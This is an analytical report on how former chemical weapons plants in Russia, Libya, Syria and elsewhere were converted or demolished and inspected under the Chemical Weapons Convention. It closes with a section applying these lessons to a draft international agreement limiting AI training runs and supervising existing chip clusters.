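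The approval process also delayed funding. By spring 2000, the United States had committed only $2.2 million of the $20.2 million it had authorised for removing equipment at Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk. Tucker and Vogel attribute this to the need for the OPCW's approval. Russia, which could pay only a tenth of its costs, was therefore waiting for permission to use American money.

Some conversions failed for commercial reasons rather than because of the treaty. The plant that began making permethrin in 1989 stopped in 1994, and the hose factory in Building 9 closed the same year because there was no demand for its hoses. Both failures came three years before OPCW inspections could have deterred customers.

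Patel is more hopeful than Ouagrham about the economics. He thinks chemical weapons plants are easier to convert than factories for armour, stealth aircraft or nuclear weapons, because the skills and technology are closer to civilian ones. He also says the Russian plants had automated production and better infrastructure than their civilian neighbours. But he warns that a government might be the only customer at first, that entering new markets could take three to five years, and that subsidies are worthwhile only if there is strong demand for the product.

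The conflict Ouagrham identified is partly deliberate. A plant that kept its alloy reactors and went on making very poisonous phosphorus compounds would probably be the most profitable to convert, but it would also be the easiest to turn back into a weapons plant. Looser conditions would have helped the owners but given up some of the safety that conversion was supposed to provide.

Jonathan Tucker, an American weapons specialist, wrote in the same journal in 1996 about converting the Soviet plants. His later article with Vogel focuses more on the risk that expertise and equipment would spread from plants and institutes that had run out of money. About half the scientific staff at GosNIIOKhT, the main chemical weapons institute in Moscow, had lost their jobs by autumn 1995. In Kazakhstan, the former director of a Soviet weapons plant at Pavlodar had sold corrosion-resistant equipment to unknown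 buyers. By this reasoning, a conversion that loses money may still be worth paying for if it keeps chemists employed and equipment accounted for.

Following that reasoning, the U.S. Department of Energy ran a programme that paid for business, marketing and production plans for the Khimprom works at Volgograd and other former weapons plants. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, criticised the programme's chemical and biological projects because officials had not reviewed them properly and because some could have had military uses.

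### What conversion cost

There is no reliable total for the cost of Russia's conversions. The available figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $19 million | Russia's estimate of its loss if it had to destroy the 16 plants | Patel |
| $20 million a year | Russia's estimate of the further economic loss | Patel |
| About 40 per cent | A general estimate of the saving from reusing standard buildings and equipment | Patel |
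| $20.2 million | U.S. aid authorised for removing equipment at Volgograd and Novocheboksarsk | Tucker and Vogel |
| 10 per cent | The share of plant demilitarisation costs that Russia could pay in 2000 | Brugger |

The first two figures come from Russia's case for permission to convert the plants, so Russia had a reason to make the losses look large. But $19 million is only about $1.2 million per plant, which is tiny compared with the $11 billion estimate for destroying the stockpile. The yearly figure matters more because it would exceed the one-off loss within a year, though it assumes that the plants would find customers.

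The American aid for two sites was slightly more than Russia's one-off loss for all 16 plants. Russia would have had to remove and destroy the same equipment if it had demolished the plants, so this comparison does not show that conversion was a bad bargain. None of the figures covers the costs specific to conversion, which are refitting the buildings, buying new equipment and paying for at least ten years of inspections.

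Private investors don't seem to have filled the gap. In June 2003 Viacheslav Kulebyakin of the Russian Munitions Agency told the Americans several times that Russia was having "great difficulty" attracting foreign investment to its converted plants. When they asked which ones, a colleague named the sarin and soman units at Volgograd and the units at Novocheboksarsk, and said Novocheboksarsk was the larger problem. Patel also saw poor prospects for joint ventures with foreign companies.

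Conversion probably saved Russia money at plants that had a product to sell and could reuse their buildings. The case that it saved money is much weaker for the nerve agent plants, which had the most equipment to lose and struggled to find investors.

### Jobs and products

Russia said that conversion would keep at least 875 highly skilled people in work, or about 55 per plant. That is far fewer than the 3,000 who had once worked at the Novocheboksarsk weapons plant alone. Most jobs in these towns depended on the civilian works, which would have survived the demolition of the weapons units.

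The products planned for the Russian plants were mostly ordinary. Patel lists herbicides, water-based paint, coolant, brake fluid ingredients, bleach in one-litre bottles, polyethylene drums and packaging film. A few were more specialised, such as a heat-resistant plastic for electrical insulation in cars and aircraft. Some of the plants were already selling such goods, while other product lines had been started and then dropped. The equipment that had made permethrin was switched to making dichlorphos, another insecticide.

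Many of these products have little to do with what the plants used to make. This is good for disarmament, because a line that bottles bleach needs no nerve agent containment and its staff have no reason to order phosphorus compounds. The change is less good for the business, because the plant gets little benefit from its old expertise.

### Could the plants make weapons again?

Destroying the filling machines and the main production train removes most of the advantage a converted plant would have over an ordinary chemical plant in making weapons, because a government that wanted to restart production would have to buy and install them again. It would still have the buildings, the utilities and some of the staff. Saving 875 skilled jobs, as Russia wanted, was a benefit of conversion, but it also preserved a small part of the capability to make weapons.

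Tucker and Vogel wrote in 2000 that Khimprom in Volgograd still had business links with countries suspected of seeking chemical weapons, and that city officials would not rule out working with Iran and Iraq. Conversion does little to reduce the risk of such countries buying ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons, because an ordinary chemical works can export these too, and Russia's controls on such exports were weak at the time.

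The more serious accusations against Russia concern weapons it never declared. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet weapons scientist, alleged that the Soviet Union had secretly made tens of tons of new nerve agents called novichoks. He said some could be made from common agricultural chemicals that the treaty's routine checks don't cover. If he is right, the declared plants may not have been the most important part of the programme.

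The U.S. government must report to the Senate on compliance every year under a condition of American ratification, cited in the State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024). The United States has used these reports to accuse Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme, which Russia denies. After the United States and Britain blamed Russia for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, the Russian Federation's *Aide Memoire on Enhancement of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) stated that the country had never had any production facilities for toxic agents apart from those it had declared.

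Two years later the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a novichok. Jakob noted in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that nobody had officially investigated the case by the end of 2021. Neither poisoning suggests that a converted plant made the agent, because an assassin needs only a tiny amount, which a laboratory far too small to count as a production facility could make.

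## Libya and Syria: one plant converted, others demolished

Libya and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention after April 2003, when the original deadline for converting weapons plants expired. Libya persuaded the other members to change the rule and turned its complex at Rabta into a pharmaceutical factory. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of air strikes and had to demolish or seal the production facilities it declared.

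### Why Libya wanted to keep Rabta

Private companies from a dozen countries helped Libya build Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*. The German firm Imhausen-Chemie played the central role and disguised sensitive shipments as supplies for a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that Libya made up to 100 tons of blister and nerve agent at Rabta before closing it in 1990. Libya reopened the site in 1995, ostensibly to make medicines, but outsiders believed the plant could still make chemical weapons.

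Libya renounced its chemical weapons in December 2003, and the treaty took effect for it on 5 February 2004. It then asked to convert Rabta, which it had earlier pretended was a pharmaceutical plant, into a real one that would make cheap vaccines and medicines for HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis in Africa. Libya based its claim of a "compelling need" largely on public health in other countries, whereas Russia had argued for conversion mainly to save jobs and money.

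According to the OPCW (2004), its Executive Council agreed because it wanted to give states outside the treaty an incentive to join. *United States Supports Libyan Weapons Plant Conversion Plan* (2004) reports that Eric Javits, the American ambassador to the OPCW, publicly backed the plan in October 2004.

US Embassy Rome's *Coordinating with Italy on Rabta Conversion* (2004) reports Italian officials' concern that if approval took too long, Libya might give up on Rabta and build a pharmaceutical plant elsewhere, free of any international controls. A converted Rabta would be open to inspectors for ten years.

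### How the parties changed the deadline

An ordinary amendment to the conversion deadline would have required a special conference and then ratification by governments. The treaty has a quicker procedure for purely administrative or technical changes to its annexes. The Council recommends the change to all member states, and the change passes if none objects within 90 days.

The United States, Britain, Italy and Libya chose the quicker procedure, although Italy feared it could still take years. An earlier change of this kind, prompted by Canada's wish to sell the shellfish toxin saxitoxin, had taken three years even though it faced no political opposition.

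To save time, Italy suggested dividing Rabta into three parts. Libya could start making medicines right away in any "clean" part that had never served the weapons programme. It would request conversion only for a "grey" part on the edge of the weapons work, and destroy the "dirty" part. American officials doubted that anyone could divide the site so neatly.

The four governments first proposed that the Council and the Conference set the deadlines case by case. France objected that this would treat states unequally, and proposed a single date of 29 April 2009 for all late joiners. According to a June 2004 cable, Scoop's *Status of Discussions on Libyan Extension Request and Rabta Conversion*, the United States replied that a fixed date would not treat states equally either, because the French date would give Libya more time than it needed but leave a state that joined in 2008 only about a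 year.

| Proposal | Latest completion date for Libya | Time for a state joining in April 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | April 2003, already past | None |
| Italy's suggestion | February 2010 | Six years |
| French text | April 2009 | One year |
| First joint draft | Whatever the Conference set | Whatever the Conference set |
| Paragraph 72bis, as adopted | Set by the Conference, at most February 2010 | Set by the Conference, at most six years |

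Germany had no objection to the joint text but disliked the procedure. Its diplomats considered a deadline a matter of substance, and they feared Russia would use the same method to extend its deadlines for destroying weapons. Any change to the treaty would also have to go through Germany's national parliament and its 16 state parliaments. Germany preferred a simple Council decision. The Americans answered that Russia could copy that method even more easily.

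Rabta also embarrassed German politicians because German firms had supplied equipment for it. By late July, Germany was saying informally that it would rather see the plant destroyed, according to Scoop's *Rabta Conversion*, another American cable.

Several governments, including Spain, Switzerland and Canada, wanted a firm time limit, American diplomats reported in Scoop's *EC-37 Discussions of Technical Change*, so the sponsors added the limit of six years from joining. They also let Libya and its African neighbours lead the campaign, so that the proposal would not look like a Western project. Libya submitted it on 16 July 2004 with 12 co-sponsors, eight of them African states.

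The Council recommended the change unanimously in October, after the sponsors won over Russia and a few other late holdouts. Germany warned that it might still have to object, only because its parliament might not finish its work within the 90 days, which included Christmas. Javits called the warning "unhelpful" in *Approval of Technical Change to Allow Conversion of Rabta Facility*. The change passed and took effect in mid-2005.

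On 30 November 2004, before the change had passed, the Conference approved Libya's request on condition that it did, according to the OPCW's *Request by the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). Libya had said it could finish the conversion within three years, so the Conference gave it three years from the date the change took effect.

### Removing the weapons equipment and building the factory

Libya divided the work at Rabta into two phases. The Council approved plans for destruction on 24 November 2004, six days before the Conference approved the conversion. As in any conversion, Libya had to destroy the specialised equipment and remove the buildings' special features. The Director-General reported that Libya's request fully met the treaty's conditions.

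Libya's industrial partner was an Italian pharmaceutical company, spelled both Pharmachem and PharmChem in American cables. Because the company was designing the factory to European Union standards, Libya had to ask the OPCW in 2009 to amend its list of planned equipment. Ahmed Hesnawy, who ran Libya's chemical weapons destruction programme, explained this to American diplomats, as recorded in Scoop's *Libya's Chemical Weapons Destruction Chief Defends Extension Request* (2009). A conversion plan has to list equipment years before the owner installs it, so even an ordinary design change can require another request to the Council.

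The Conference's three-year limit put Libya's deadline in mid-2008. By November 2009 Hesnawy was describing completion at the end of December as "on schedule", so the deadline had moved at least once. Libya had also asked for more time in October 2009, but Hesnawy's reasons mostly concerned a separate plant for destroying its stockpile. Among other things, he blamed a local environmental campaign, which the American embassy found hard to believe given how tightly the government controlled the country.

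Scoop's *Follow Up On Transparency Measures for the Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference* (2009) reports that an Italian source told the Americans Pharmachem had finished its work by then. Libya still had to buy the chemicals for making the medicines, and the source suspected it of stalling to get more "compensation" from other countries. This was one person's opinion, but it points to a weakness in the view the Americans took in the dispute over Russia's plants, that a conversion is complete only when the plant starts civilian production. Under that rule, an owner who wants concessions can delay completion by not buying raw materials.

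Libya had declared three production facilities. According to the OPCW (2011), the Secretariat certified the conversion of the last two, Rabta Pharmaceutical Factories 1 and 2, in 2010. The OPCW counts them separately although they belong to one complex. UN Tribune counted two demolitions and one conversion in *Libya Case Provides Lessons for OPCW Inspectors in Syria* (2013), but the OPCW's certificates suggest one demolition and two conversions.

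The cost of the conversion is unclear. Neither the Conference's decision nor the American cables give a price. Libya's main expenses would have been the destruction work, Pharmachem's contract and the inspections.

### Did Rabta make medicines?

Libya had detailed production plans for the plant. A document on the website of BAIB, a Turkish exporters' association, lists ingredients for HIV medicines that the plant would make, including zidovudine, nevirapine and lamivudine, in quantities of one to three tonnes. A second unit would make 13 medicines for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis within three months. According to the document, the plant could make more than 25 kinds of active ingredient.

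There is little sign that Rabta ever supplied Africa with cheap medicines. Civil war broke out in Libya in 2011, a year after the OPCW certified the plant. *Ministries of Health and Industry discuss reactivation of Libya's pharma industry* (Zaptia, 2021) reports that in July 2021 the two ministries were considering how to restart the plant, first with short-term foreign investment and later with a long-term plan. A later news item from the Italian Trade Agency describes more talks about restarting the raw materials factory, after local production had been stopped for about 15 years.

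The conversion worked as disarmament, because the weapons equipment is gone and the site stays under inspection. But it seems to have failed as a public health project, even though public health was the main argument for changing the treaty.

### The dispute over Syria's hangars and tunnels

The treaty took effect for Syria on 14 October 2013, less than two months after a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. American intelligence put the death toll at more than 1,000. Syria denied responsibility but agreed under Russian and American pressure to give up its chemical weapons (AFP, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria*, 2026).

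The Council set Syria a far tighter timetable than the treaty's. Syria had to destroy its production, mixing and filling equipment by 1 November 2013, and it met that deadline. A Council decision of 15 November then gave it until 15 March 2014 to destroy the production facilities. The same decision set a final deadline of 30 June 2014 for destroying most of the declared chemicals, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament.

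Syria missed the March deadline because of a dispute over seven hardened aircraft hangars and five underground structures. Syria proposed to make them inactive by welding the doors shut and putting obstacles inside. Robert Mikulak, the American representative at the OPCW, told the Council in January 2014 that Syria could undo these measures within days. He wanted Syria to collapse the hangar roofs and block the tunnels by collapsing sections of them.

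The treaty's text supported the American position, because the duty to destroy covers buildings as well as equipment. Syria's proposal was closer to closure, which the treaty allows only as a temporary step before destruction or conversion.

Syria's position had some merit, since it had already destroyed the equipment and an empty hangar cannot make sarin. But some of its declared facilities were mobile filling units, which need little more than a sheltered place to park. For such a programme, a bombproof building that hides vehicles from satellites is a useful part of the production capability.

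The Council settled the matter on 24 July 2014 with different terms for the two types of structure:

| Structure | Syria's proposal | Final terms | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven aircraft hangars | Weld the doors shut and add obstacles | Raze to the ground | Inspectors confirm the demolition |
| Five underground structures | Block the entrances and add obstacles | Seal permanently so that nobody can enter | Remote monitoring equipment and annual inspections of the seals |

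Both sides compromised. Syria had to demolish the hangars, which it had wanted to keep standing. The Americans agreed that Syria could leave parts of the tunnels intact, as long as the OPCW could keep checking that nobody had reopened them.

The fighting delayed the work and kept inspectors away from some sites. The OPCW did not confirm the destruction of the last facilities until 2018, four years after the Council's deadline.

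### Why Syria's plants were not converted

Syria could in principle have applied for conversion under paragraph 72bis. In 2004, Italian officials hoped that a longer conversion period would encourage Syria to join the convention. Syria joined nine years later to avoid being bombed, so the incentive does not seem to have influenced its decision.

Conversion was hard to justify in Syria because of the type of building. Rabta was a chemical factory with workshops, utilities and staff that a medicine producer could use. A hardened hangar or tunnel has few civilian uses, and none that obviously amounts to a "compelling need". Its thick walls and concealment, which make it expensive to build, are also the features inspectors would most want to eliminate.

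Governments also trusted Libya more than Syria. Libya had volunteered to disarm, and Rogelio Pfirter, then the OPCW's Director-General, praised its officials for their dedication and thoroughness. The United States and Britain were helping it write its proposal. This trust was partly a political choice, since Libya had previously passed off its weapons plant at Rabta as a pharmaceutical factory. Syria had no powerful Western sponsor, and many governments believed it had just gassed its own citizens, so leaving it an empty building looked to them like allowing it to prepare for another attack.

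War would probably have ruled out conversion in Syria anyway. A government that is losing control of its territory can't promise inspectors ten years of access to a plant. If Libya's civil war had begun two years earlier, Pharmachem might never have finished the factory. The Arms Control Association's *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya* explains that violence near the country's remaining chemical stocks in 2015 and 2016 led other countries to ship them to Germany for destruction, following the example set in Syria. Insecurity also stopped OPCW inspections of the converted plant in 2023.

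### What inspectors missed in Syria

In June 2024, the OPCW reported that it still could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete, although it had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The UN Secretary-General forwarded the report to the Security Council (Guterres, 2024, *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*).

Inspectors had known for years that Syria's declaration had problems. Syria amended it 19 times between 2014 and the end of 2023, according to the OPCW. The amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities involving five more chemical warfare agents, and a substantial number of munitions. News reports in 2014 described the added production facility as a site for making ricin, a poison from castor beans.

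Visits to declared sites provided some of the evidence. Samples that inspectors took at two of these sites between 2020 and 2023 contained chemicals that Syria's declaration did not explain. At Barzah, a government research centre, a sample from 2018 contained a Schedule 2 chemical. Syria also reported in 2021 that an attack on a former production facility had destroyed two chlorine cylinders from the 2018 Douma attack. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders at a different site, 60 kilometres away, and nobody had told the OPCW about the move.

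Inspectors could use these clues to prove that the declaration was wrong, but not to find the rest of the programme. That became possible only after Assad's government fell in December 2024. From March 2025 the new authorities let OPCW teams visit undeclared sites, interview people who had worked on the programme and copy its records. In January 2026 the authorities handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages.

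The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been part of the programme, and that the teams had visited 20 by March 2026. At least two of the visited sites might belong in Syria's declaration. A sample from one undeclared site contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another contained traces suggesting nerve agents.

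Inspectors could lose evidence even when the government cooperated. Former weapons experts told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The team had to wait months for security to improve, and when it arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them in December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. Inspectors found what may have been the parts there.

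In October 2025, the Council had prepared for similar problems through the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). If Syria finds weapons that it can't store or move safely, it may destroy them on site under a plan agreed with the Secretariat, without waiting for the Council's approval. The Council said that the arrangement sets no precedent.

The undeclared munitions that the teams found in May 2026 included rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In August, Syria destroyed the 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In early November, inspectors also identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical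 weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

According to Abdulghany in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Syria's new government amended the country's declaration on 15 June 2026 to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites. But 19 of the 26 questions the Secretariat had raised about the declaration were still open at the end of June. The Director-General estimated that the work in Syria would need about €12.3 million in additional funding for 2027.

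Libya's declaration also had gaps, because the country was still hiding some of its chemical weapons when the OPCW certified Rabta in 2010. It declared them in November 2011 and February 2012, after Muammar Gaddafi fell, according to the Arms Control Association. Nothing suggests that the hidden weapons were connected to the converted plant, so inspectors could have checked Rabta perfectly and still missed them.

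A conversion regime controls only the sites it knows about, so one for AI clusters would miss any that nobody declared. Demolition has the same limit, so this is no reason to prefer it. By 2018 Syria had eliminated every production facility it had declared, but it still had undeclared bombs eight years later. In both Libya and Syria, the hidden weapons came to light only after the government that hid them lost power.

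## Inspecting converted plants from 1997 to today

Governments had declared all 23 converted plants, so inspectors never had to search for them. For ten years after each conversion, inspectors had the right to enter the plant at any time. They have used that right sparingly, and by the early 2020s the visits had almost stopped.

### The 23 conversions by state

At the end of 2007 there were 19 certified conversions, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2007* (2009). Fifteen were in Russia, three in the United Kingdom and one in a country that has asked the OPCW to keep its name secret. Libya's two factories at Rabta brought the total to 21 in 2010. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2012* (2013) records that one plant in Iraq and one in Russia had not yet received certificates at the end of 2012. The OPCW told a UN conference in 2019 that, by the end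 of 2018, states had destroyed or converted every plant declared up to then.

| State | Plants converted | When the OPCW certified them |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 16 | 15 by the end of 2007, the last between 2013 and 2018 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | By the end of 2007 |
| Libya | 2 | 2010 |
| Iraq | 1 | Between 2013 and 2018 |
| Unnamed state | 1 | By the end of 2007 |

The dispute over the meaning of "completed" lasted for years. Russia counted the soman plant at Volgograd as finished in June 2003, but the OPCW did not certify it until 2007. The last Russian plant was the VX-type plant at Novocheboksarsk.

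India is not in the table because its conversion was temporary. It turned its last production facility into a plant for destroying its chemical weapons, on the understanding that it would demolish the building afterwards.

The OPCW's public reports don't reveal where the unnamed state's plant is, what it used to make or what it makes now, because the OPCW treats the country's name as highly protected information. Other governments have to rely on what the OPCW tells them in confidence.

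### Three old British sites

The three British conversions, at Nancekuke in Cornwall, Randle in Cheshire and Rhydymwyn in North Wales, had little in common with the Russian ones. All three sites stopped making and storing chemical weapons in the late 1940s or early 1950s, according to the *Annual Report for 2017 on the operation of The Chemical Weapons Act* (2018) from BEIS, the British business ministry at the time. They fell under the treaty only because its definition of a production facility reaches back to January 1946.

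Inspectors visited British production facilities most often in the first few years. BEIS counts eight inspections in 1997 and 19 by the end of 2000. It counts only 11 more in the next 14 years, or about one visit to each site every four years, and none from 2015 to 2017.

This seems a reasonable use of inspectors' time. The sites had been out of weapons work for more than four decades when the treaty took effect, and Britain had no obvious reason to revive them. But it also means three of the 23 conversions did little to test whether inspection works.

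### Iraq's late conversion

Iraq joined the treaty after Libya and declared its chemical weapons in March 2009. It had five production facilities and planned to destroy four and convert the fifth. The 2005 amendment was supposed to give late joiners firm dates. But at the end of 2011, Iraq's request to convert was still pending and none of the five plants had a deadline, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2011* (2012).

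Security explains part of the delay. The OPCW made its first weapons-related inspections in Iraq in May 2011, by helicopter, with help from the UN mission there. The teams flew over the four plants that Iraq meant to destroy. Inspectors can see from the air that a building is in ruins, but a flight would be of little use at a converted plant, where they need to check what happens inside.

Iraq had converted its plant by the end of 2018. Five years later, inspectors could not get to it.

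### What inspectors do on a visit

When inspectors visit a converted plant, they mostly check whether it matches the state's latest annual report, the facility agreement and the conversion plan.

Inspectors first check whether the plant has specialised equipment again, such as a new high-nickel alloy reactor. They can also compare the raw materials on site with the declared products. For example, a paint factory has no use for a large order of phosphorus trichloride. If they have doubts, they can take samples.

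The OPCW measures inspection work in inspector-days, the number of inspectors multiplied by the days they spend on an inspection. Inspections of production facilities averaged about 15 inspector-days in 2007 and 12 or 13 in 2024, or roughly four people working for three days.

Inspectors report questions they can't resolve on site as "uncertainties" or, in less serious cases, as "issues requiring further attention". The OPCW then takes them up with the state.

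### How often inspectors went

Worldwide figures show the same decline as the British ones.

| Year | Inspections | Plants visited | Inspector-days | Share of all OPCW inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 17 | 13 | 258 | 1.2% |
| 2011 | 12 | 11 | 160 | 1.0% |
| 2012 | 14 | 13 | 204 | 1.7% |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 0.7% |

Inspectors never spent much of their time at production facilities. In 2007, they spent 17,462 inspector-days watching states destroy their weapons stocks, almost 70 times as many as they spent at production facilities.

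The earlier rows also overstate how closely inspectors watched converted plants, because they include plants that states had not yet finished destroying or converting. Of the 11 plants in the 2011 row, only six had already been converted, the OPCW reported, and four were the Iraqi plants that inspectors saw from the air. Since 21 conversions had been certified by then, inspectors visited none of the other 15 converted plants that year.

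The only inspection in 2022 was at a former weapons plant in Russia, according to a draft annual report by the OPCW (2023). The pandemic was still limiting its other inspections that year. In 2023 the OPCW planned four inspections of converted plants in Libya and Iraq but cancelled them all because of the security situation in both countries, so inspectors visited no production facilities that year. They returned to Libya in 2024 and visited two converted plants, which must have been the two at Rabta. The OPCW reported no inspection in Iraq that year.

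In its 2025 paper for the UN, the OPCW wrote that it "regularly inspects" the former weapons plants that are still subject to verification, but three visits in three years is less frequent than "regularly" suggests.

### What happens after ten years

One reason for the decline is that most converted plants are no longer subject to inspection. According to BEIS, the Executive Council's decision of 16 February 2012 requires at least one more inspection of each plant after its first ten years, followed by five years of monitoring. Six of the 14 inspections in 2012 took place under this decision.

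The monitoring is light. In Britain it consisted of annual reports from the government to The Hague. Britain's final declarations for Nancekuke and Randle ran to 16 February 2017, exactly five years after the Council's decision. For plants already past the ten-year mark, the five years therefore seem to have started on the day of the decision. BEIS expected monitoring of Rhydymwyn to end in 2018. The *Annual Report for 2021 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* no longer lists a yearly report on converted plants among the UK's duties.

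The Council in effect set an end date for the treaty's open-ended checks. For a plant converted today, they would end about 15 years after certification. The rule, as BEIS describes it, applies to every plant. It may well be sensible for a British site that last made weapons around 1950, but it is harder to justify for a plant that made nerve agent in the 1980s and still has some of the same staff and buildings.

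Seven of the 23 plants are still under monitoring, according to an undated page by India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC. The OPCW presumably now treats the other 16 as ordinary chemical plants or disused sites. An ordinary plant that makes organic chemicals comes under the treaty's industry inspections only if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemicals contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. In 2012 the OPCW inspected 137 of the 4,289 plants in this category. At that rate an average plant would be inspected about once every 31 years, though the OPCW tries to pick the plants that matter most.

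Even after a plant has left the system, any member state can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site in another member state. The host cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Council can stop the visit. No state had asked for one by late 2025.

### What inspection costs

The OPCW's reports count inspector-days and its budgets count euros, so the cost of inspecting a converted plant takes some estimating. In 2017 the OPCW had a budget of €67.8 million, of which it set aside €29.1 million for verification, according to IDSA (2017), an Indian defence research institute. Dividing the verification budget by a year's inspector-days gives an average cost per inspector-day. The total for 2012 makes a low estimate and the much smaller total for 2024 makes a high one:

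€29,129,200 ÷ 11,660 inspector-days ≈ €2,500 per inspector-day

€29,129,200 ÷ 3,530 inspector-days ≈ €8,250 per inspector-day

The true figure for 2017 probably lies between them, because states were still destroying weapons stocks that year and inspectors had to be there. The rest is multiplication, using 15 inspector-days for a typical visit:

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
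| One visit (15 inspector-days) | €37,500 | €124,000 |
| Ten years at about the British pace (two visits low, three high) | €75,000 | €370,000 |
| Ten years with one visit a year | €375,000 | €1.2 million |
| Both visits to Libya in 2024 (25 inspector-days) | €62,000 | €206,000 |

These averages include a share of the headquarters' work on declarations and other overheads, so one more visit would cost the OPCW less. But prices have risen since 2017. The OPCW increased its budget for 2024 and 2025 to make up for more than a decade of inflation, and the Libyan visits may have cost more than the figures in the table. The estimates also leave out the host's costs for escorts, paperwork and lost working time.

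These estimates exclude the cost of rebuilding a plant, which is much larger. The United States authorised $20.2 million just for removing equipment at two Russian sites, an average of $10.1 million each. Even at the high estimate, ten annual visits would cost little more than a tenth of that average. Inspection costs are therefore unlikely to decide whether a conversion is affordable.

Some host states have paid their verification bills late or not at all. The OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) lists unpaid bills for verifying weapons and production facilities, along with unpaid membership contributions, as a cause of "significant financial issues" in recent years. The OPCW had to top up its cash reserve and keep part of its budget unspent as a precaution. A rule that the owner pays works only if the inspecting body has enough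 money to operate while it waits for payment.

### How much does a clean record prove?

The OPCW has not reported that any converted plant went back to weapons work. It says its inspectors met their aims at every inspection in 2007, 2011 and 2012, and that no inspection in 2011 or 2012 ended with an "uncertainty". Eight weapons-related inspections in 2011 and four in 2012 left lesser issues that needed further attention, but it is not clear from the public summaries whether any of these were at converted plants. The seven such cases that the OPCW listed for 2007 all concerned storage or destruction sites.

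The record is better evidence for the years when inspectors visited often than for recent years. Inspectors visited three plants from 2022 to 2024, so if seven plants are still under monitoring, at least four had no visit in that period.

A visit reveals something about the months before it. To make nerve agent in a converted plant, a government would have to install new reactors and probably a filling line, run them, remove everything, and clean up before the next inspection. This takes time and leaves traces, some of them chemical. Inspectors who come once a year have a fair chance of noticing, but a determined government might manage the whole job if visits were four years apart.

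Inspectors may come at any time and the owner isn't supposed to know when, so even a rarely used right to inspect should deter some cheating. But the deterrent is weak when everyone can see that inspectors can't travel, as in Libya and Iraq in 2023. War also makes it more likely that somebody other than the government will take over the plant.

A bigger problem with the clean record is that a government that wanted chemical weapons would be foolish to make them in a building that foreign inspectors had a standing right to enter. If a state was cheating, as Libya was when it hid part of its stock, its converted plants would probably still look clean. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that the 23 plants stayed out of weapons work while inspectors were visiting them, but weak evidence that the five governments gave up chemical weapons altogether.

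## What proposed AI agreements would do with existing clusters

The most detailed draft agreement on limiting AI training would leave most large clusters in place and let their owners use them for other work under supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft in 15 articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity. They want governments to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

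The draft bans the largest training runs for everyone, with no exception for a joint project. It lists a globally monitored development project only as a possible condition for lifting the limits later. Even the leading American and Chinese companies would therefore have to find other uses for their clusters.

### The limits on training

The draft's rules depend on the size of a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
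|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the main limit below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. A five-week run on 100,000 chips would use about 120 times the limit. The low limit leaves room for better training methods, which have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. The draft also restricts research into such methods, because otherwise a limit that was safe at first could soon become dangerous.

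The separate limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these are free to download. Governments could not stop people from using them, but the limit might keep anyone from improving them much.

A developer planning a medium-sized training run must submit the training code and an estimate of the FLOP it will use, and give officials supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. The agreement's technical staff could allow larger runs for purposes they consider safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

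### Which clusters the draft covers

A "covered chip cluster" is any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips that can each perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have a fast connection between machines, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

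The threshold depends on how long a cluster would take to break the ban. At half their top speed in a fast, low-precision mode, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours, so its owner could finish a banned run before inspectors arrived.

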